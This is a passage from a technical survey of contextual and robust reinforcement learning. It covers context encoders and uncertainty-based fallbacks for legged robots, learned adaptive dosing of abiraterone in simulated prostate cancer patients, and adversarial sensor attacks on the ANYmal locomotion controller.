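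$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(c_t) - \phi(h_t)\rVert^2\right].$$

In GRAM the context is 26 numbers: the friction, the added mass, the strength of each of the twelve motors, and a small offset in each of the twelve joint angles. The vector has eight numbers, and the history covers the last 16 steps, about a third of a second.

While the encoder learns, Kumar and colleagues let the student control the robot using its own estimates, which are random at first, and pair the resulting histories with the true vectors. If the teacher were in control, the data would contain only smooth walking, and the encoder would not be trained on the stumbles that its own errors cause. Queeney and colleagues also collect this data with the student.

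The designer must choose one finished version of the teacher before training the student. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, avoid this choice by training both at once, so the encoder learns to match a vector that keeps changing. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* still uses the basic method of learning with the true context in simulation and recovering it from history.

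### Histories the encoder has never seen

Training determines the encoder's output only for the kinds of history that occur in training. For any other history, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and sometimes no correct output exists. For example, none of GRAM's 26 numbers describes a slope or a foam floor, so the teacher never produced a vector for either.

Extrapolation can still work. Kumar and colleagues trained their 12 kg robot with loads of up to 6 kg, yet it carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. It also crossed a foam mattress in every trial, although it had trained only on rigid ground. But the training doesn't guarantee such results, and an ordinary encoder gives no warning when it extrapolates badly.

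A policy that knows the true context can still fail outside its training conditions, as Ren and colleagues showed in tests with loads above the training range. Grooten and colleagues ran a similar test in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game with about 500 cars. They trained policies on the most ordinary 80% of the cars and tested them on the rest. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar cars with which each policy completed a lap.

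| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100.0 |
| True context given | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Encoder, two stages | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
| Encoder, one stage (SPARC) | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100.0 |

On two of the three tracks, the policy that received each car's true properties finished with fewer cars than the policy that received no context. The two-stage encoder also did worse than no context on the Nürburgring, by far the longest track. Grooten and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained against a single version of the teacher can overfit to some parts of the context space. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the small differences on Grand Valley are weak evidence.

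### A spread of estimates

Queeney and colleagues detect unfamiliar histories using a design from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021). Osband and colleagues give the example of a network that looks at a drawing and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "rabbit" and "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have seen too few drawings. More training data would help only in the second case, but an ordinary network gives the same output in both.

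Their remedy is an epinet, a small network whose output they add to that of the main one. Besides information from the main network, it receives a random input ξ:

$$\phi(h_t,\xi) = \phi_{\text{base}}(h_t) + \phi_{\text{epi}}(h_t,\xi).$$

Running the same history through the network with several values of ξ gives several estimates. If they agree, the history resembles the training data, and if they differ, it probably does not.

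The estimates differ on unfamiliar histories because the epinet has a part with fixed random weights and a trainable part that learns to compensate for it on familiar histories. In an invented example, suppose the fixed part adds 0.3 to the estimate for one random input and −0.3 for another on familiar histories. The trainable part learns to add −0.3 and 0.3, so the two estimates agree. On an unfamiliar history, the fixed part might add 0.5 and −0.4. If the trainable part still adds −0.3 and 0.3, the estimates now differ by 0.3.

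An epinet needs much less computation than an ensemble of separate networks such as SIRSA's. In Osband and colleagues' image tests, a network with an epinet predicted several labels jointly better than an ensemble of 100 networks did, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. GRAM draws eight random inputs at each step and needs to run the main network only once.

### From the spread to a fallback

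Let $\hat\mu_t$ be the mean of the eight estimates and $v_t$ their total variance, summed over the components of the vector. GRAM gives the policy a blend of the mean and a reserved vector $z_{\text{rob}}$:

$$\hat z_t = \alpha_t\,\hat\mu_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,z_{\text{rob}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\left(-\beta\,\max(v_t-\delta,\,0)\right).$$

Here α is the weight on the estimate, not the fraction of worst cases in CVaR. The reserved vector is all zeros, so the blend shrinks the estimate towards zero as the variance grows.

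The designer sets δ and β after training, using variances recorded in familiar conditions. The 90th percentile of these variances becomes δ, and β takes the value that makes α equal to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the two percentiles are 0.10 and 0.20. Then β is ln(100)/0.10, or about 46, and the weights are:

| Variance | Weight α on the estimate |
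|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 |

This calibration sets the false alarm rate. In a familiar run of 20 seconds (1,000 steps), the policy would receive a shrunken estimate on about 100 steps and almost pure zeros on about ten steps. Because the designer has no examples of unfamiliar contexts, the calibration does not determine how often the method fails to detect one.

The policy also has to learn to walk cautiously when it receives the reserved vector. In each round of training, Queeney and colleagues assign some simulated robots to adaptive training, in which the policy receives the teacher's vector. The rest undergo adversarial training, in which the policy receives only zeros and a second learner, the adversary, pushes the robot's body forwards, backwards or sideways 5% of the time. The adversary learns which direction does the most harm. Over the course of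 training, the change in speed that a push causes rises from 0 to 1 metre per second.

The assignments alternate each round, so a single run can contain both kinds of training. Zero is a convenient choice for the reserved vector because the teacher's vectors start close to it. Training moves them away only where knowing the context increases the reward.

### Results in simulation

Queeney and colleagues trained every policy on flat, solid ground with −1 to 3 kg of added mass. They compared GRAM with adversarial training alone ("robust"), ordinary teacher-student training ("contextual") and domain randomisation. The robot had to follow commands for speed and direction. Scores run from 0 to 1.

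The "near" conditions were an added mass of 6 kg, a slope of 5°, ground roughness of 5 cm and a frozen back hip joint. The "far" conditions were an added mass of 9 kg, a slope of 10°, ground roughness of 10 cm and a frozen joint chosen at random. The last three rows of the table show versions of GRAM, each with one element changed.

| Policy | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
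| Robust | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Contextual | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM without the fallback at run time | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM, adaptive and robust runs kept separate | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM scored nearly as well as contextual training in familiar conditions and nearly as well as robust training in the far ones. Even in the far conditions, the weight α was low at certain moments but moderate on average, so the policy still used its estimate much of the time rather than falling back completely.

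Detection contributed little to these scores. When the fallback was removed at run time, the policy still scored 0.55 in the far conditions, compared with 0.58 for the full method, and it did no worse in the other conditions. Mixing the two kinds of training within a run mattered much more, since keeping them separate lowered the far score to 0.46. A likely reason is that in mixed runs the policy has to use the teacher's vector immediately after a push has thrown the robot off balance, which also makes its adaptive walking more robust.

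The version with two separate policies tests detection more directly, because it depends entirely on switching at the right time. It scored 0.41 in the far conditions, no better than contextual training, although a robust policy on its own scored 0.59. Either it switched too rarely or too late, or the robust policy could not recover from the positions in which it took over.

In another test, Queeney and colleagues widened the range of training masses to include 9 kg. With a 9 kg load, contextual training then scored best and robust training was too cautious. GRAM's variance stayed low because training had included that load, and it performed about as well as contextual training. If the designer can foresee and simulate a condition, including it in training works better than relying on a fallback.

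### 105 trials on a real robot

The first version of Queeney and colleagues' paper, from December 2024, contained only simulations. The revised version adds trials on a real Go2, which ran the policies from simulation without further training. The robot had to walk 6 m at a commanded speed of 1 m per second. The trials covered seven tasks and three policies, with five trials of each combination.

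All three policies succeeded in every trial of the four moderate tasks: a normal floor, a frozen back hip, and slopes of 5° up and down. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, robust training 8.7 and contextual training 9.4. Contextual training was the slowest even on the normal floor, where its score in simulation suggested it would be the fastest. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real robot, so even the normal floor did not fully match the training conditions.

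The results on the three hard tasks differed much more:

| Task | GRAM | Robust | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Many of the contextual policy's failures happened when conditions changed during a trial, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam. The robust policy failed because its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck.

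GRAM clearly outperformed contextual training, but its advantage over robust training could be due to chance. If those two methods were equally reliable, all three failures would occur under robust training about 11% of the time. Fifteen successes are also too few to show that GRAM is very reliable, since a robot that fails one trial in ten on average has a 21% chance of succeeding 15 times in a row. The hardware trials did not include GRAM without its fallback, so they do not show whether the robot succeeded because it detected unfamiliar conditions or because of the mixed training.

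### What the variance cannot detect

The variance measures how unfamiliar a history is rather than the error in the estimate. Ren and colleagues' encoder overestimated the robot's load throughout the crossing, even though the load was within the training range. If GRAM's encoder made such an error, all eight estimates could share it, and the policy would keep relying on them.

The variance can also be low when the history is ambiguous, for the same reason that SIRSA's four networks can agree on an average peg size. This happens because the design is meant to separate a lack of training data from real ambiguity. A robot that has to allow for ambiguity also needs a belief or an uncertainty set.

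An attacker can exploit the same weakness, as with SIRSA. If the attacker replaced a heavily loaded robot's readings with a recording of it walking unloaded, the history would look familiar and α would stay at 1. Unfamiliar readings would be more likely to trigger the fallback, but the policy also receives the current readings directly, and changing the context vector does not correct them. Queeney and colleagues' trials did not include learned attacks on the sensors, which a later section covers.

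Correctly detecting a bad estimate helps only if the fallback suits the situation. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM depends on how well its adversary represents the worst conditions, and that it may fail in extreme ones. Training against pushes evidently helped on foam and slippery ground, but that is no reason to expect the robot to cope with a reversed motor, which needs the opposite command rather than a steadier gait.

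How reliably an epinet detects unfamiliar data is also uncertain. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers on pictures from outside the training categories. The epinet did slightly better than an ordinary network or an ensemble, but it could hardly tell these pictures from familiar ones. Lu and colleagues call epinets "far from the complete solution". Their test measured confidence by the probability of the predicted label, whereas GRAM uses the variance between estimates, so the result does not show that GRAM's detector fails. It does show that a model can perform well on familiar data and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar data.

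### A robot that stops trusting its camera

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, apply the same idea to a Go2 with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the ground ahead. Their teacher receives an accurate map of the terrain. On ordinary terrain, though not on obstacles that require a jump, training hides the map with a probability of 0.4, so the teacher also learns to walk by feel. The student predicts the teacher's terrain vector from the camera images, along with a variance σ² for each component. If the error in a component is *e*, the loss is

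$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The first term penalises the network for predicting too little variance when its error is large, and the second for predicting too much. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error for images of that kind. Unlike GRAM's variance, this variance rises when an image is ambiguous. For example, it rose sharply while the robot was jumping over a gap because the edge had moved out of view, although the camera was working properly.

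High variance alone is therefore a poor reason to ignore the camera. Wang and colleagues train a separate gate on images they have corrupted with noise, rectangular patches or a blocked view. The gate either passes on the terrain vector or replaces it with zeros. They avoid blends like GRAM's because their policy was trained only with a complete vector or with zeros. To prevent rapid switching, an open gate closes when its score falls below 0.5, but a closed gate opens only when the score reaches 0.8.

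In simulation with severe visual corruption, a student whose teacher had never practised without the map failed every trial on all five kinds of terrain. When the teacher had practised without the map, a student with no gate succeeded in 73% to 96% of trials, depending on the terrain, and adding the gate raised this to between 95% and 100%. As in GRAM, most of the gain came from training the fallback behaviour, but here the gate also made a clear difference.

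Wang and colleagues know which images they corrupted, so they can measure how often their gate misses corruption, which GRAM's calibration does not show. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate missed 3% of steps with the kinds of corruption used in training and 24% of steps with two new kinds, stripes and oval reflections. It wrongly closed on no more than 0.4% of clean steps.

The real robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials with corrupted images. All seven failures were on stairs, and five involved artificial motion blur, which averages each image with earlier ones. Blur may have caused the most failures because it was not among the corruptions used to train the gate and because a blurred image still looks like terrain. The fallback works without the camera, so it cannot judge a jump over a gap. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their corruption tests only on terrain that a robot can cross by feel.

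Another approach is to judge a policy by its results. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) uses CVaR to train policies at several levels of caution. After deployment, a bandit algorithm tries them and settles on the one with the highest returns. On a real Go2, it found the best policy for unfamiliar terrain within two minutes. This method doesn't need to recognise unfamiliar data, so it could also respond to an error that leaves the sensor history looking normal. But it learns from the outcomes of whole episodes, which is too slow to help a robot that is about to fall.

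### Adding caution after training

All these methods require the designer to prepare the cautious behaviour during training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead adds it to a finished policy without changing any network. The method starts with an agent trained by model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which learns to predict the next state and reward and trains its policy on these predictions. The agent therefore already has a policy, a network *V* that estimates the value of a state, and an ensemble of prediction models.

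Before each action, a planner simulates variations on the policy's next moves. An adversary shifts every predicted state $\hat s_{k+1}$ by a small amount δ, within a radius ε, to the nearby state with the lowest value. The value of a plan follows step by step:

$$V_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1}, \qquad \delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} V(\hat s_{k+1}+\delta),$$

where each step continues from the shifted state, and the last one uses the trained value network. Suppose that one action leads to a state worth 10, but a state just beside it, in which the robot is falling, is worth only 2. Another action leads to a state worth 8, with nothing nearby worth less than 7. The original policy prefers the first action and the pessimistic planner prefers the second.

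Plans can lead to states where the learned models are wrong, and the adversary's shifts add to the risk. The planner therefore stops a simulated run when two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a set threshold. In a test on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, planning with this threshold made the policy more robust, while planning without it was worse than not planning at all.

Herremans and colleagues changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the torso mass and friction of a one-legged hopping robot. Performance declined less than with the original policy in every case, including when two properties changed at once. The pessimistic shifts were often the only source of the improvement on the hopper, while ordinary planning with the same models already provided a good part of it on the arm.

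The designer can choose the level of caution after training, and the agent needs neither a range of training contexts nor an encoder. But the planner never identifies the context, so it is as cautious after a thousand steps with the same heavy torso as it was at the first. Its adversary looks for states that are bad for the original policy in the original environment, which may not be the worst states once the environment changes. Herremans and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

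Choosing the settings took some trial and error. Longer plans helped the hopper up to about 70 steps, beyond which prediction errors built up. A larger radius also helped up to a point and then lowered performance. With plans of 20 steps, half the length used in the main hopper tests, planning each action took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds on powerful graphics cards, whereas the Go2 in GRAM's trials chose an action every 0.02 seconds on its onboard computer.

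## Dosing a cancer drug: patients whose parameters are never observed

A doctor treating advanced prostate cancer cannot measure the context directly, as the designers of a walking robot can by weighing its load. A drug's effect depends on how many cancer cells already resist it and how strongly the other cells hold those back, and no routine test measures either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the patient as a hidden context and trains policies that decide each month whether to give the drug. (This is a different Xie from the one behind SIRSA.) All the patients in the experiments are simulated.

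### Keeping some of the cancer alive

The disease is metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, which has spread and keeps growing even though treatment has cut the patient's testosterone to very low levels. The drug abiraterone stops the cancer cells from making testosterone. Patients normally take it every day until the cancer progresses. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reports that this takes a median of about 16.5 months. By then the drug has killed most of the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones grow without competition.

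Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that they regrow and compete with the resistant cells for nutrients and space. The doctor tracks the tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Under the AT50 rule, treatment stops when PSA falls below half its pretreatment level and restarts when PSA returns to the full pretreatment level.

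*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot trial of this rule. The median time to progression was 33.5 months for 17 patients on adaptive therapy and 14.3 months for 16 on continuous treatment, and the adaptive group spent 46% of the time off the drug. The trial was not randomised, and the comparison patients had chosen standard dosing. *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (Mistry, 2021) objected to an earlier report on 11 of the patients because the groups might have differed in blood values that predict the outcome, such as haemoglobin. The 2022 paper shows that the groups had similar tumour grades and PSA levels, but it does not compare them on those blood values.

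Pausing treatment is not enough by itself. The 2025 review *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* describes earlier trials that paused hormone treatment on a fixed schedule and found little or no difference in outcomes. For one such trial, Zhang and colleagues blame the months of continuous treatment before the first pause. In their simulations, that treatment left almost no sensitive cells to compete.

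### The tumour as a contextual MDP

Xie and colleagues use the tumour model that came out of the pilot trial. It follows the number of sensitive cells *S* and resistant cells *R*:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here κ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and *u* is 1 on the drug and 0 off it. With λ = 0.95, the drug cuts the capacity for sensitive cells by 95% and does not affect resistant ones. The growth rates are about 0.021 per day for sensitive cells and 0.012 for resistant cells, and a common factor β scales both. The parameter α, unrelated to CVaR here, measures how strongly sensitive cells hold back resistant ones.

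Resistant cells decline whenever α*S* + *R* is greater than κ. Sensitive cells need to fill only about a sixth of the capacity for this to happen when α = 6, compared with about half when α = 2. Zhang and colleagues assumed α was 2 before the trial and estimated it at 6 afterwards. In their simulations, cycling the drug can control the tumour indefinitely when α is 6 but only delays failure when it is 2.

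The state is the number of sensitive cells and the number of resistant cells. At each of 65 visits, 28 days apart, the action is to give the drug or withhold it until the next visit. The policy receives a reward of 1 for every month in which the tumour stays below 1.2 times its starting size, and the episode ends when the tumour reaches that size. The return is therefore the number of months without progression, up to 65 (about five years). The context consists of the patient's α and β and the initial numbers of sensitive and resistant cells.

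The doctor sees only the ratio of PSA to its pretreatment level. In the model, all cancer cells produce the same amount of PSA, so the ratio shows how much the tumour has grown or shrunk but not what share of it is resistant. The amount per cell is unknown, so the doctor can't work out the total number of cells from PSA either. At the first visit the ratio is 1 for every patient, so the doctor can't tell their contexts apart.

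### A memory in place of an estimate

The patient's response to treatment then provides the missing information. If 30% of a tumour is resistant, PSA can hardly fall below 30% of its starting level, because the drug doesn't affect those cells. If only 1% is resistant, PSA can fall much further. The speed of regrowth during a break in treatment also helps to distinguish patients.

The policy is a recurrent network that carries a memory of 64 numbers from one visit to the next. At each visit it receives the PSA ratio, its previous decision and four other facts, such as the time since treatment last started or stopped. It has no separate encoder and learns only from the return, so whatever it infers about the patient is mixed into its memory, and a doctor cannot read off an estimate or its uncertainty. Using GRAM's test for unfamiliar histories would require adding an encoder that outputs both.

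Xie and colleagues trained each policy for 2,000 rounds with 512 new simulated patients per round, about a million in all. To create each simulated patient, they picked one of 32 real patients to whom the model had been fitted and varied the two initial cell numbers, typically by about 20%. In the main experiments, they kept α at 6 and β at 8, so only two of the four context parameters differed between patients.

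Every policy must also give the drug at the first visit and whenever measured PSA is at or above its pretreatment level. This precaution comes from the pilot trial and is not the kind of safety guarantee discussed in the pendulum section.

### How many simulated patients are enough

A policy that does well on its training patients may do worse on new ones. Suppose the training patients are *N* independent draws from a population, and the policy is the best possible one for those *N*. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average return over the whole population falls short of the best achievable by at most

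$$T\bar r\left[\sqrt{\frac{2(|A|-1)\,|H|\,\log(1+8T\sqrt N)+2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right].$$

*T* is the number of visits, $\bar r$ the largest reward per visit, |*A*| the number of actions and |*H*| the number of possible histories. The theorem requires finite numbers of states, readings and actions.

The bound is useless for this problem because there are too many possible histories. Even if PSA had only two possible readings, 65 visits with two actions would allow about 9 × 10³⁸ histories, and *N* would have to be larger still, so the bound guarantees nothing with a million patients.

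A second theorem replaces the count of histories with a smoothness condition. For every policy, the return may change at most in proportion to the change in the patient's parameters. With four context parameters, the error then shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many patients. The tumour problem does not meet this condition, because the return under continuous treatment is a whole number of months and can therefore differ by a full month between two almost identical patients.

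The paper also shows how to establish smoothness from the dynamics, provided that similar patients have similar probabilities for the next state. It measures this similarity with total variation distance, which fails here because the tumour model has no randomness. L1 distance failed with reversed motors for the same reason. Both theorems also assume that training finds the best policy for the sample, which no method for training neural networks guarantees.

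Testing a finished policy requires much weaker assumptions. Returns lie between 0 and 65 months, so we can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages. With 95% probability, the average over 1,000 new patients is within 2.8 months of the population average. That is accurate enough for the main comparisons below, but the bound applies only to patients from the same simulated population.

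### The advantage over AT50, and where it comes from

With exact PSA readings and a correct model, the learned policy kept 1,000 new simulated patients free of progression for an average of 50.4 months, compared with 29.6 for AT50 and 15.8 for continuous treatment. Patients received the drug in 30% of months under the learned policy and 29% under AT50. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the cancer progresses more than three months sooner than it would under continuous treatment. The learned policy harmed 0.2% of patients, and AT50 harmed 28.4%.

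Much of this gap depends on how progression is defined. Off the drug, a small tumour of sensitive cells can grow by almost 80% in 28 days. AT50 may withhold the drug at one visit because PSA is just below the pretreatment level, and by the next visit the tumour may be far above the limit of 1.2. The simulation then ends the episode, although the tumour would still have responded to treatment. The learned policy avoids this by treating in shorter, more frequent courses, with an average of 12.9 per patient compared with 6.2 under AT50.

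When Xie and colleagues counted progression only if the tumour was growing under treatment, the learned policy and a rule that gave the drug only when the safety rule required it both scored 53.8 months, and AT50 scored 52.6. They reasonably prefer the stricter definition, which counts progression on or off the drug, because a large tumour is dangerous either way. In the pilot trial, though, patients whose cancer progressed during a break restarted the drug and could return to the cycles if they responded, which is closer to the looser definition. The 21-month advantage under the stricter definition therefore mostly measures how well a policy times restarts between monthly visits. A fixed rule that restarts the drug earlier than AT50 might achieve part of it, but the paper does not test one.

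### Errors in the PSA reading

To model measurement error, Xie and colleagues add a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to the logarithm of the PSA ratio at each visit, so a reading can be up to 18% too low or 22% too high. Errors of this size are realistic, since two PSA tests must differ by about 19% before a doctor can rule out ordinary variation.

The errors can also keep the safety rule from triggering. A tumour at 1.2 times its starting size can give a reading of 0.98, just below the level at which treatment must restart. The average for the policy trained on exact readings fell from 50.4 to 33.0 months, and AT50 fell from 29.6 to 16.5, barely above continuous treatment.

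The defence is to train the policy with the same random errors. A policy trained this way scored 44.5 months with errors and 45.9 without them. The second score is 4.4 months lower than that of a policy trained without errors. Training with noisy beliefs hardly helped in the football experiments, but it may work better here because the dosing policy has a memory and can compare several readings before it acts.

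That would work less well if the errors persisted. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, fitted a different tumour model to PSA records and allowed successive errors to be related. In a simulation based on one patient, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months while the tumour did not change, so repeated tests would only have confirmed the wrong reading. An error in the pretreatment measurement would also persist, because it shifts every later ratio by the same factor. Xie and colleagues draw each error independently and test neither case.

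### Dynamics that shift during treatment

The second defence deals with changes in α and β. Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of values, with α between about 2 and 18 and β between about 6 and 10. Each month, the simulated patient follows one of these pairs. An adversary picks the pair with probability ρ, and otherwise the choice is random. The adversary is a second network that takes the PSA readings as input and learns to make the cancer progress sooner. Training alternates between four updates of the adversary and one of the policy.

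The table gives average months without progression for the simulated test patients. The policy in the last row trained with ρ = 0.25.

| Policy | Model correct | PSA errors | Random shifts (ρ = 0) | Adversary in a quarter of months | Adversary every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| Trained without errors or shifts | 50.4 | 33.0 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
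| Trained with PSA errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 18.8 |
| Trained with shifts | 48.8 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

Worst-case training, which can make a policy overcautious, lost only 1.6 months here when nothing went wrong. It added more than 7 months under random shifts and under an adversary that acted in a quarter of the months. It also helped against PSA errors, which were not part of its training. The paper recommends combining the two defences where PSA errors matter, but reports no policy trained with both.

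Most of the gain may come from simply varying the dynamics. A policy trained with the adversary in only a tenth of the months did just as well under random shifts and under the adversary at ρ = 0.25. A policy trained on random shifts alone would show whether this is true, but the paper does not include one.

The result against the strongest adversary is less certain. With 32 new pairs of values, the advantage at ρ = 1 shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9. Training runs also varied enough that, on the original pairs, the best of the three runs without shifts and the worst of the three with shifts both scored 21.5 months. Because the adversary is a trained network, a better one might lower every score.

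Like the adversary in GDR-MDP, this adversary can make changes no real patient would show, such as competition that is weak one month and strong the next. Random monthly shifts also tend to cancel out over five years. A patient whose α stays at 2 would be a different and perhaps harder test, and only the adversary at ρ = 1 could produce anything like it.

### The 32 fitted patients

The simulator is based on 32 patients, 17 from the pilot trial and 15 who received continuous treatment. On simulations of these patients, the policy trained without errors or shifts scored 48.4 months, compared with 25.3 for AT50 and 14.7 for continuous treatment. Xie and colleagues then trained new policies on a broad population that did not use the patients' fitted cell numbers. In this population, α ranged from 2 to 8, β from 6 to 10, and the resistant share of the tumour from 0.1% to 50%. The new policy trained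 without errors or shifts scored 48.6 months on the 32 patients. With PSA errors, it scored 26.9 months, while a policy trained with those errors scored 42.1.

So a designer doesn't need to know the exact mix of patients in advance, as long as the training range includes them. But these tests reuse the same equations, with α = 6 and β = 8 for every patient, and both values lie inside the broad ranges. Only the initial cell numbers come from individual patients' records. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that patients share the other parameters "almost certainly incorrect", and the model fitted three patients poorly.

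### When the equations are wrong

Changing α and β cannot correct an equation that has the wrong form. Browning and colleagues give an example in which the drug halves the growth rate of resistant cells, but the fitted model assumes it has no effect on them. The model can still match a patient's records by using an average rate. If the patient is on the drug 30% of the time, that average is about 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 of the rate off the drug. Under continuous treatment the true rate is 0.5 of the rate off the drug, so the model would overestimate resistant growth by 70%. A good fit under one schedule is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate under another, including the new schedule that a learned policy creates.

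Successful treatment also makes the model harder to correct. Browning and colleagues prove that when adaptive therapy keeps resistant cells rare, the information about their growth rate falls with the square of their share. Cutting their share to a tenth leaves about a hundredth of the information. Zhang and colleagues could estimate this rate because they had records of patients whose cancer had progressed under continuous treatment.

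The reward may also be incomplete. It is no lower for a tumour at 1.1 times its starting size than for one at half that size, although a larger tumour may be more likely to spread. Browning and colleagues simulated this risk for one patient. Adaptive therapy almost certainly delayed this patient's progression, but it delayed new metastases in only about 27% of simulations. That figure depends heavily on an assumed rate of spread.

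### What a clinical test would have to show

The first fully randomised trial of adaptive therapy, ANZadapt, should report in 2027. It compares a pause-and-restart rule like AT50 with continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The trial planned to include 168 patients, according to Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* page, and ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page lists it as in follow-up. The main outcome is the time until treatment fails while the patient is taking the drug, and the secondary outcomes include progression on scans, survival and quality of life, according to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen.

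The trial can show whether pausing the drug helps, but not whether a learned policy should decide when to pause. Testing that would require a new trial that randomly assigns patients to the learned policy, to AT50 or a rule that restarts earlier, or to continuous treatment, all with the same visit schedule. The learned policy would have to improve survival or delay progression on scans, because it acts on PSA and the cancer can progress without a rise in PSA. The new trial would also have to count progression during treatment breaks, since nearly all of the simulated advantage over AT50 depends on it.

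## A walking robot with falsified sensor readings: failures that random tests miss

The errors in the simulated PSA readings were random, so a policy with a memory could partly average them out. Errors that arrive in a harmful order are harder to withstand. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find harmful sequences of errors for two controllers of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Team CERBERUS had used one of these controllers to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots explore tunnels, caves and underground urban sites. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* that four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 m there without falling. Under attack, the same controller lost its balance on a flat floor.

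### Two controllers, with and without memory

The simpler controller is a small network that receives the commanded speed and the current readings of the robot's joints, speed and tilt. It has no camera or memory, so it infers nothing about the load or the ground. If it falls, the cause is how it reacts rather than a wrong context estimate.

The challenge controller also receives 208 height readings of the surrounding terrain. A recurrent encoder combines them with readings from the body's own sensors and carries a memory from one time step to the next. Its output, which Miki and colleagues call a belief state, is a single vector like the output of Kumar and colleagues' encoder, not a probability distribution. The encoder learns to match the vector of a teacher that receives the true terrain, friction and outside forces. When the robot stepped onto a slippery platform, the encoder detected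 the low friction and the robot took faster steps. When it stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the encoder lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the correction after the foot left the foam.

In training, Miki and colleagues corrupted the height readings, sometimes so heavily that they contained no information. The encoder learned to ignore them in such cases and rely on the body's own sensors. But the noise model described in the paper covers only the height readings, and an attack on the robot's orientation readings corrupts the data the encoder falls back on.

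A false orientation reading affects the action in two ways. The last part of the network computes the action $a_t$ from the body's current readings $o_t$ and the encoder's vector $b_t$, which itself depends on those readings, the heights $e_t$ and the memory $h_t$:

$$b_t = \phi(o_t, e_t, h_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, b_t).$$

A wrong tilt reading can therefore corrupt both the immediate response and the inferred friction or terrain. Shi and colleagues did not separate these two effects, so their study shows that the controller as a whole can fail, but not how much of the failure comes from a wrong context estimate. They could separate the effects in simulation by giving the false reading only to the encoder in one test and only to the last part of the network in another.

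### An adversary with realistic limits

The adversary is a second policy, also trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the same readings as the controller and chooses a new disturbance every 0.02 seconds. Against the challenge controller it could use three channels:

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction, 0.5 radians per second for turning |
| Orientation error | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
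| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons in either direction |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

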